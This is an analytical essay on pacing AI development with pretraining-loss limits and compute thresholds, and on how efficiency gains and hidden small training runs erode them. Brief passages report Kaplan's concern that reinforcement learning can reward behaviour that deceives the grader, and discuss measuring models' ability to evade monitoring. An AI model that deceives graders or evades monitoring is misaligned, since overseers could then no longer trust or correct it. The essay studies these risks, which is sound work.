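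Anthropic's figures fit this account reasonably well. According to Techkoll, METR later added that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which would have left Anthropic with less catching up to do.

More puzzlingly, METR's researchers found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, or in METR's own similar index. They had expected both to speed up in 2026 as well, because they expected lower loss to reflect greater intelligence at least in part.

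On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note that had received less review than METR's usual reports. They think models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. If OpenAI's models improved first mainly in this way and then mainly through pretraining, the index could keep rising steadily despite a sharp bend in the loss curve.

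The history of the index supports part of this explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing collection of posts, finds that the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly moving at the time, so a regulator watching loss would have missed the acceleration.

### Kaplan's reply

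Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and drew attention to the same gap. His figures, as oaoage reports them, compare loss with Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Sonnet models | 130 |
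| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which received much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o. The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss fell by only about 0.002. Ivanov uses a figure of 16.6 points a year for the frontier's progress on Epoch's scale. If Anthropic's scale is similar, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about 16 months of progress. A regulator who measured only loss would have missed almost all of it.

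GPT-4.5 poses a different problem, because it had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have prevented OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. But GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model, so lower loss did accompany greater capability when the models' later training was more similar.

Pachocki could reply that reinforcement learning only draws out intelligence that pretraining has already produced. In his account, GPT-4's pretraining made the "o" series possible, and a model with much worse pretraining might have gained far less from reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable argument that a loss limit would eventually slow progress after pretraining too. The argument does not help much in the short term, because nobody knows how much more developers could get out of the pretrained models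 they already have.

To estimate how much progress happens at a fixed loss, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date, using models released between January 2025 and July 2026. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The leading models with public parameters improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52 percent as fast (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent).

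If this applied to the leading companies, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not apply, particularly if a limit left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Companies would then move researchers and computers into those areas, and progress there could speed up. Still, halving the pace would be a large effect for a rule that depends on one number, and it could be the right amount.

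Kaplan objects to this shift of effort on grounds of safety as well as speed. He argues that developers would concentrate on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than continuing to improve pretraining. Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that deceives the grader, so a loss limit could leave the industry with somewhat less capable models that are harder to trust. Kaplan also warns that developers could alter the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test.

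He proposes using several measures together instead. According to oaoage, they would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. In September, it had already published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing capacity.

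These additions suit Kaplan's main aim, which is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A rule meant to protect oversight should presumably measure whether models can escape it. But that ability can only be detected by testing a working model, so measuring it brings back the timing problem that loss was supposed to solve. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than it first appears. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and both want continued progress to depend on whether people can monitor the models. They differ mainly over how far a limit can rely on loss.

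### What builds up behind a limit

A limit on finished models does not stop researchers from finding better architectures, data and training methods and testing them in small runs whose loss stays above the limit. Companies can also keep buying chips. This unused progress is called an overhang, because a developer could apply it all at once when the limit ends.

The amount could be large. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. That growth would reduce loss by about 10 percent under the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. If the same curve held today, a company that had waited for a year at a loss of 0.76 could train a model with a loss of about 0.68, crossing the whole of Pachocki's window in one training run. This is only an illustration, since the curve came from much smaller models and different text.

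Larsen and colleagues consider the overhang one of the proposal's main weaknesses. The company could use its stored research as soon as other developers relaxed the limit, or it could break the agreement and quickly return to nearly its original rate of progress. Someone could also steal or leak the research. Zach Stein-Perlman similarly suggests in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that pacing would probably end suddenly if China stole the accumulated methods.

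Nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem. If a rule moved computers from research to serving customers, companies could later move them back. If it delayed the use of finished models, more capable models would accumulate inside the companies. Larsen and colleagues think a loss limit would create slightly less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because developers could use post-training improvements immediately.

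A limit can also be worthwhile even if it creates an overhang. It does net harm only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. A year spent developing better monitoring tools could be valuable even if capabilities then caught up. The limit might last indefinitely, or developers might lift it in small steps, so that they never released all the stored progress at once. Pachocki's series of limits would allow this if each step was small and the milestones were demanding.

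Larsen and colleagues worry that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for a company to turn one into an AI researcher better than any human, using post-training alone. The company could then most likely build even more intelligent systems without crossing the loss limit. They consider this plausible but uncertain, and conclude that a lasting slowdown would eventually have to restrict more than perplexity.

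Overall, they think the proposal would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing development. They assess a simple version in which companies agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. A reasonable third party would have to judge compliance, and developers could amend the standard as its faults became clear. They think the benefit of having any real standard probably outweighs the risk of distracting from better ones. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also limited research into better pretraining methods.

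## How fast efficiency gains erode a fixed compute threshold

A compute threshold stays where lawmakers put it, while developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. How quickly this weakens the threshold depends on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations at the start will later need fewer:

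operations needed after t years = C / g^t

President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would have taken 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later in late 2026. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would have taken 10^26 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23. Both figures are below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

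A developer that used 10^26 operations in late 2026 got the same results as it would have with 2.7 × 10^27 in 2023 if efficiency each year tripled, or with 2.2 × 10^28 if it grew sixfold. If lawmakers leave the threshold unchanged, the capability of a model trained at that threshold therefore rises a great deal.

### Where the growth rate comes from

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement expected from extra compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for other inputs.

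Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to 231 models, using tests from 2012 to 2023. For each model, they had its size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on standard collections of text. They compared about 90 versions of a scaling law by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit, then fitted one in which every parameter and every token of training data became more useful each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months (g = 2.8), with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

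This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It ends in 2023 and measures only how well models predict text, so it excludes gains from post-training.

A later study used benchmarks instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To separate better methods from bigger budgets, they needed to know how much capability extra compute buys when the methods stay the same. Meta had trained several sizes of model with the same recipe in three generations of its Llama models, so they fitted a line to each generation:

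capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. On average, k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. To get a year's improvement in b with unchanged methods, a developer would have needed about six times as much compute (e^(0.297 / 0.168)).

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 models give an estimate of fourfold efficiency growth a year, and the Llama 3.1 models give twentyfold. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 figure less but had no strong reason to exclude it. Allowing for the uncertainty in each generation, their full range is 1 to 50.

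The central estimate is higher, at ninefold a year, when it is based on the models with the most efficient methods rather than the most capable ones. That may be the better figure for judging a threshold, because a threshold starts to fail as soon as the most efficient developer can train the kind of model it was meant to cover with less compute than it specifies.

The growth rates in these two studies have very different consequences for a threshold of 10^26:

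| Efficiency growth per year | Basis | Operations needed after three years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Slow end of the 2024 estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 2.8-fold | Central 2024 estimate | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 6-fold | Central 2025 estimate | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 50-fold | Fast end of the 2025 estimate | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

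At the slow end of the 2025 estimate, where g is 1, the threshold would not erode. At the fast end, four A100 chips could do in about a week what had recently taken 10^26 operations. Neither extreme is a sensible basis for a law, so a legislature planning several years ahead would have to choose a rate in between. Neither study covers 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster.

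### Gains that appear only in large runs

The formula assumes that better methods help a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is probably wrong. They tried to reproduce an estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency grew 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To do this, they removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total, and others they took from the research literature added less than another factor of ten. Together these explain less than a 100-fold gain, which leaves most of the estimated 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

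They then compared the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, with the LSTM, the architecture it replaced, by training models of each at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the amount of compute typical of 2023 training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change of architecture reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and training data, which also matters more in large runs, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. With a factor of 2.6 for everything else, the total gain is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

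The extrapolation is long, running from models with at most 29 million parameters to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which is itself nearly eight thousand times below 10^26. The exact multipliers are also sensitive to how steeply the LSTM improves with scale. But the small-scale result is more direct and suggests that someone restricted to very small runs has gained far less from a decade of research than the headline figure implies.

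New training methods help developers with large compute budgets more than those with small ones. A company that can use 10^26 operations gets nearly the full benefit, so it may soon be able to build an equally capable model with 2 × 10^25. A group limited to 10^22 operations benefits less. The first developers to get below a 10^26 threshold would therefore probably be leading companies that regulators already know about.

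It also means that erosion should slow down as the necessary training run gets smaller. Suppose new methods improve efficiency sixfold a year for runs above 10^25 operations but only threefold below that. A capability that initially requires 10^26 operations would need 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. In the third year, the requirement would fall only to 9.3 × 10^23, twice what it would be at a constant sixfold rate. These rates are invented, but they show why the later years of any projection are the least reliable.

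A low cap benefits most from the fact that some algorithmic improvements pay off only in larger training runs. If everyone had to stay below the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose, those improvements would be of little use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only as long as there is enough training compute to take advantage of them. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers may fail to recognise methods that pay off only at larger scales if they can test them only in small runs, so limits on compute could also slow algorithmic progress. A cap at 10^26 would hold back progress much less, because developers could still discover and use methods that work well at 10^25.

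Scale dependence can also distort the efficiency gains that companies report. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3 times. But part of that gain appears only because the company used three times as much compute. At 10^25 operations, the 2026 methods might produce a model that the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match, a gain of 2.5 times.

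Davidson thinks the difference is small if companies measure progress every few months, as he guesses they do. He is asking whether AI systems doing AI research could keep accelerating without more chips. A regulator assessing erosion would want a slightly different measurement, the number of operations the 2026 methods need to match the 2025 model. In Davidson's example, the saving would be a little less than 2.5-fold, because the matching run would be smaller still. Davidson asks companies to publish the data for his comparison, and a regulator could use the same scaling curves to measure erosion.

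### Frontier models below the American threshold

Kaplan gave the clearest evidence of erosion in December 2026, when he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that many of the models had used much less, and that outsiders usually overestimate the figures. He also clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

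According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could do research as fast as it likes and stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning require a lot of it. A company can therefore own an enormous number of chips and still use a modest amount of compute to train each model.

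How much efficiency gains weaken SB 53 depends on a company's largest run. If Anthropic has started even one run that it intended to take past 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer and the law's company-wide duties apply. But the law requires a report at release only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could release most of its 2026 models without one. A company that kept every run below the threshold would never become a frontier developer, and in Kaplan's view it might still be able to compete with the leaders.

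Nobody outside Anthropic knows which models are below the threshold, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the word "most" allows for the largest models to be above it. He guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, exceeded 10^26, and that some earlier Opus models did not. If so, SB 53 covers the most capable Claude models but misses some slightly less capable ones. That is tolerable for a reporting law, but a pacing rule with the same threshold would have left Anthropic free to release several improved models within a year.

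In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish explains that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He says that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A company rarely has a commercial reason to ask for a rule that affects it most, which makes the disclosure more credible, but the disclosure also helps Anthropic argue that its methods are the best in the industry.

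Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP offsets a tenfold gain in efficiency. Such a gain takes about 25 months if efficiency triples each year, or about 15 months if it grows sixfold each year.

### How small a hidden training run could become

Some proposed international agreements would monitor only large groups of chips, on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model without one. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is very bad news for such plans. The main example is Plan A, which would make new algorithms public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Developers using the monitored clusters would have to advance fast enough to stay ahead of whatever people could build with unmonitored chips. backslashN thinks people may already be close to being able to train a dangerous model on unmonitored chips.

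At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for H100 chips, 6,400 of them could perform 10^26 operations in six months. The table shows how many would be enough to produce an equally capable model in six months as methods improved:

| Years of progress | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 1 | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 710 | 180 |
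| 3 | 240 | 30 |

Even 6,400 H100s is fewer than the 10,000 that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find at one site. They expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips. The necessary cluster would shrink to that size in a little over two years if efficiency grows sixfold a year, and in almost four years if it grows threefold a year.

Besides obtaining these chips, a hidden project would have to run experiments, gather data and hire people who know how to train large models. The scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found should also slow the decline in the lower rows of the table. But Plan A would give the project the newest methods without it having to develop them, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban the research that produces them. Another commenter in the same discussion concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's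 designers had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

Nesov replies that the important number is the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities, which may still be high. He guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that methods introduced in 2026 are about three times as efficient. Reproducing that model would then take about 10^26 operations, and matching its successors would take more. If those guesses are right, monitoring large clusters would still work for now, but it is unclear for how many more years.

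### More models cross the line as budgets grow

Developers have also been increasing the size of their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run uses 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about a year and a half.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts that the number of notable models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP will grow from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use a thousand times as much compute as the largest models at the time of the forecast. Epoch AI also finds that the hardware for such runs is growing quickly, with the record for computing capacity in a single data centre doubling every seven months since August 2024.

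The forecasts may be too high if other developers resemble Anthropic. Companies can use a growing stock of chips for experiments and for serving customers without making their largest training runs much bigger. Forecasters also have incomplete data. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI identified models that might have exceeded 10^25 operations by checking whether their benchmark scores were as high as those of models known to have exceeded it. As methods improve, more models will reach those scores with less compute, so a high score will become weaker evidence of a large training run.

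Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on the purpose of the rule. As training budgets grow, a regulator flooded with reports about ordinary models may want to raise the threshold, but as efficiency improves, one worried about dangerous models below it may want to lower it. If the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, growth in the number of models above the threshold is no reason to raise it, because a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will usually be more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2026. If the aim is to examine only the most advanced models, as under the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, the threshold has to rise with the frontier.

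A pacing rule meant to stop models from reaching a particular level of ability before safeguards are ready needs a compute threshold that falls over time, while one meant only to restrain the leading developers could use a threshold that rises.

### Computation spent on answers

Training compute does not include the operations a model performs when people use it. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 operations. If the model instead reasons for 50,000 tokens in each of a thousand attempts, and the user keeps the best answer, the total is 10^19, which is 100,000 times as much. These extra operations may make the answer far better, but they do not change the model's training compute.

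OpenAI's first reasoning models show how large the effect can be. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, the version of o1 set to reason at length, and believes OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48 percent for GPT-4o to 77 percent for o1-high on a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from extra training, which probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and some came from letting the model reason for longer. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

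Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the models cost more to run. By that estimate, a developer could have used this one innovation to reach the same capability with a tenth of the training compute it previously needed.

Most thresholds count the compute used for reasoning training. But this compute can improve a model much more than the same amount spent on pretraining, so two models with equal totals may differ widely in ability. Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training had been rising about tenfold every three to five months, and expected that it could soon make up most of the total.

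Tools also make a model more capable without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model a much better programmer by letting it use external tools and databases. Developers and users can add tools or allow more reasoning long after training, so a regulator can classify a model correctly when it is new and still underestimate what people will do with it later.

A limit on training could even encourage this. A company that had reached the limit could use its idle chips to run more copies of its existing model, or to let each copy reason for longer, including on AI research. A treaty that monitored chips would give regulators some control over that work, since running a model at scale also takes many chips, but a law that only counted training operations would give them none.

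### Lowering the number on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by a fixed factor every year. If the factor matches the annual growth in efficiency, the threshold continues to correspond to the same level of capability. Companies can plan for the reductions, and nobody has to test a model to know which threshold applies.

However, the drafters have to know the growth rate in advance, and any error compounds each year. If they assume threefold growth and efficiency grows sixfold, the threshold will be twice as high as it should be after one year and eight times as high after three. If they make the opposite mistake, it will be eight times too low after three years. The 2025 benchmark study does not rule out growth rates that would produce far larger errors.

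A falling threshold also covers smaller developers. If it fell sixfold each year, after three years it would be 4.6 × 10^23 operations. A training run of that size would cost about $320,000 at the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, which many universities and small companies could afford. This is presumably why Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations applies only to large developers, but that restriction exempts small developers who could by then build a dangerous model cheaply.

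An agency could measure progress and revise the threshold every year instead of fixing the schedule in advance, but the tools for measuring progress are still crude. Ho and colleagues tested their benchmark method on simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and it usually detected the change within two or three months. In simulations with no change, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation. In real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from about April 2024, close to the introduction of reasoning models.

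Epoch AI doubts that updating the threshold would be enough, even with good measurements. If only pretraining methods were changing, regulators could keep up by revising the threshold from time to time. But developers now also rely on reasoning training, distillation and synthetic data, and nobody knows how much capability each adds per operation or how they interact. A single lower threshold would still count all those operations equally.

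### Comparing each run with the largest

A regulator could also define the threshold as a share of the largest training run so far, without having to estimate algorithmic efficiency. For example, if the rule applied to any run with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest, and the largest used 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25 operations.

The regulator would need every leading developer's figures, which companies normally keep secret. McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic's limited disclosure puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. The regulator could collect the figures in confidence, but it would have to publish the threshold, and anyone could then multiply it by ten to find the size of the largest run.

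One very large training run would also raise the threshold for everyone else. If a company trained a model with 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26, and developers that had been above it could fall below it without their models becoming any safer. The most efficient companies would be the most likely to fall below it, because they need the fewest operations to compete. So this version suits a regulator that wants a manageable number of models to examine, but it handles Anthropic's 2026 models badly.

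A pacing rule could instead limit how much larger the next training run may be than the largest so far. Suppose that without the rule, developers would increase training compute 4.5-fold a year while efficiency grew sixfold. Effective compute, the product of the two, would grow 27-fold a year. If the rule let training compute only double each year, effective compute would still grow twelvefold, and if the rule froze training compute, it would grow sixfold.

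Capability in the benchmark study rises with the logarithm of compute, so a complete freeze on training compute would slow progress by about 46 percent, or about 58 percent with threefold growth in efficiency. The slowdown would be larger if many new methods work only in bigger runs, and smaller if companies redirected the chips to research or longer reasoning. Although the slowdown would be substantial, progress would continue through efficiency gains, which the rule would not control.

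### Setting the threshold in effective compute

A fixed limit on effective compute seems to avoid erosion by efficiency gains, because a developer that became six times as efficient could use only a sixth as many operations.

This requires an efficiency figure for each developer, because an industry average would be too lenient on the most efficient developers and too strict on the others. The figure also depends heavily on the methods chosen as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. A law would have to specify the reference architecture, training recipe and test, because otherwise a developer could choose the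 comparison that gave it the lowest total.

Efficiency gains can vary with the size of a run, but before a large run a developer can compare its new methods with the reference methods only in smaller ones. Davidson imagines a mixture-of-experts model that is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer that measured the gain at 10^20 would report a planned run of 10^25 operations as 1.1 × 10^25 in effective compute, when the correct figure was 4 × 10^25. If the limit were 2 × 10^25, the regulator would approve a run twice as large as the rule allowed, even though the developer had reported its measurements honestly.

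After a model is trained, testers can work out its effective compute by comparing its performance with that of earlier models. But that comparison already measures capability, so converting the result into operations adds little. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes measuring the pace of progress directly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which remains useful until models master all of its benchmarks. Before training, effective compute is a forecast of capability expressed in operations, so a limit based on it can be only as accurate as the forecast.

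## How well capability can be known before a model is trained

A limit on effective compute, like any rule that applies a capability threshold before training, requires a forecast of what the new model will be able to do. The forecaster has to estimate the model's loss, the benchmark scores a model with that loss will get, how much post-training will add, and what those scores mean for real work. Developers can forecast loss well, but the other estimates are less reliable. Regulators care most about performance on real work, which is the hardest to forecast.

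### From compute to loss

OpenAI showed in 2023 that a developer could forecast the loss of a very large model. It very closely predicted GPT-4's final loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code, using models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) says the purpose of such forecasts is to let developers budget and plan.

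The developer trains a series of small models and fits a curve to their losses:

loss = floor + A / C^α

Here C is training compute, the floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are constants the developer estimates from the small runs.

Suppose a developer's runs of 10^21 and 10^22 operations reach losses of 0.90 and 0.82. If the floor is 0.50, the avoidable loss fell from 0.40 to 0.32, or by a fifth for a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, four more tenfold increases would bring the loss to about 0.63 at 10^26 operations. But if the floor is 0.60, the same two results imply a loss of about 0.66. The difference of about 0.03 is larger than the window from 0.68 to 0.70 that worries Pachocki. Developers can narrow the difference by training more small models, which takes little compute compared with the final run.

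The method assumes that the large run uses the same recipe as the small ones. The forecast loss may be too high if part of that recipe helps more at larger scales.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that some scores rise steadily as models grow, some level off and some get worse, so no simple formula fits them all. Loss is also an average over every token, which can hide how well a model predicts the few tokens that matter for a task.

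For example, suppose one token in every hundred is the answer to an arithmetic problem and the rest are easy text. If the model's probability for the correct answer rises from 10 to 90 percent, its average loss falls by only (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) / 100, or about 0.022. That is as much as the loss of OpenAI's models fell in a typical year before 2026. A model could achieve the same fall by predicting all hundred tokens slightly better, without improving much at arithmetic.

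*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its losses on individual tokens and its benchmark scores earlier in training. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. The network also worked on families of models it had not been trained on. Because it needs scores from the run it is forecasting, it can help a regulator decide whether to let a run continue, but not whether to let one start.

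Forecasts made before a training run have been less reliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably. It adds that most methods need either a family of models trained at several sizes or scores from many models, neither of which a developer has for a new architecture.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It fits a curve directly from training compute to accuracy, without using loss, and finds that scores on several popular benchmarks follow the curve well. The disagreement may arise partly because researchers choose different benchmarks and extrapolate over different ranges.

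*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used the results of models trained with less compute to predict how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve problems. That model was trained on 300 billion tokens with about 2.16 × 10^22 operations. The predictions were useful when they drew on models within a factor of about 100 of its compute. When they drew only on smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable.

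This result came from one family of models, far below the frontier, on one benchmark. If the same factor applied to a run of 10^26 operations, a developer would have to train a test model with about 10^24 operations to forecast its scores. That test model would already be at the ceiling in the MIRI draft agreement. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss needed a much smaller share of the final run's compute, about one ten-thousandth.

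### What post-training adds

Zhang and colleagues try to include post-training in the forecast. They collected scores for about 7,000 models with public parameters, most of which other people had post-trained in many ways. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98 percent of models score below, as a measure of what a developer can achieve with good post-training. At 10^24 operations, this estimate was 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems.

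They then fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next few months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On hard mathematics, more of the newer models scored above the boundary than intended, and the boundary kept rising.

These results are encouraging for short forecasts, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested old forecasts only on new models within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. A regulator who has to approve a training run larger than any before it needs a forecast outside that range. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary without more compute.

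Reasoning models were a change of this kind. OpenAI's reasoning models gained 22 points on Anthropic's capability index with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend line on four measures of capability. It fitted each line to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the scores of models released over the following six months, then repeated this with later dates. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A forecast made in early 2024 by extending the old line would have missed both the jump and the faster improvement.

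Progress on the fourth measure did not speed up. This measure comes from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not concentrated on in reinforcement learning. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the acceleration may not be general. It also could not determine the exact rate of growth, because several other curves predicted almost as well as the best one.

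Training methods may change more often as AI does more of the research. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has become twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. A forecaster who extrapolated from that period would have expected about half the progress that followed.

### What a capability index measures

Forecasting capability requires a scale to measure it on. Single benchmarks soon become too easy, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast much later models' scores on benchmarks hard enough for them, because those benchmarks do not exist yet. A capability index avoids this problem by putting many tests on one scale.

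The usual method is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who had taken different tests. In the version Epoch AI uses for a mathematics index, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer program searches for the values that best fit all the results at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks.

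If a is 1, two models with abilities of 1 and 2 have chances of 50 and 73 percent of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1. On a very easy question, with a difficulty of −3, their chances are 98.2 and 99.3 percent, so this question hardly distinguishes them. Benchmarks of different difficulty therefore measure models in different ranges, and models that took several benchmarks link them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, explains that the index can then estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks.

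The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a gain of 20 points equals the difference between those two models. Under the formula, equal gains in points multiply a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor, but they need not correspond to equal gains in danger.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, like degrees Celsius. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. In some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, even a small chance of success would be transformative, and improving that chance further would matter less. A regulator can therefore use an index to rank models, but can't justify a limit of, say, 170 points without studying what models near that score can do.

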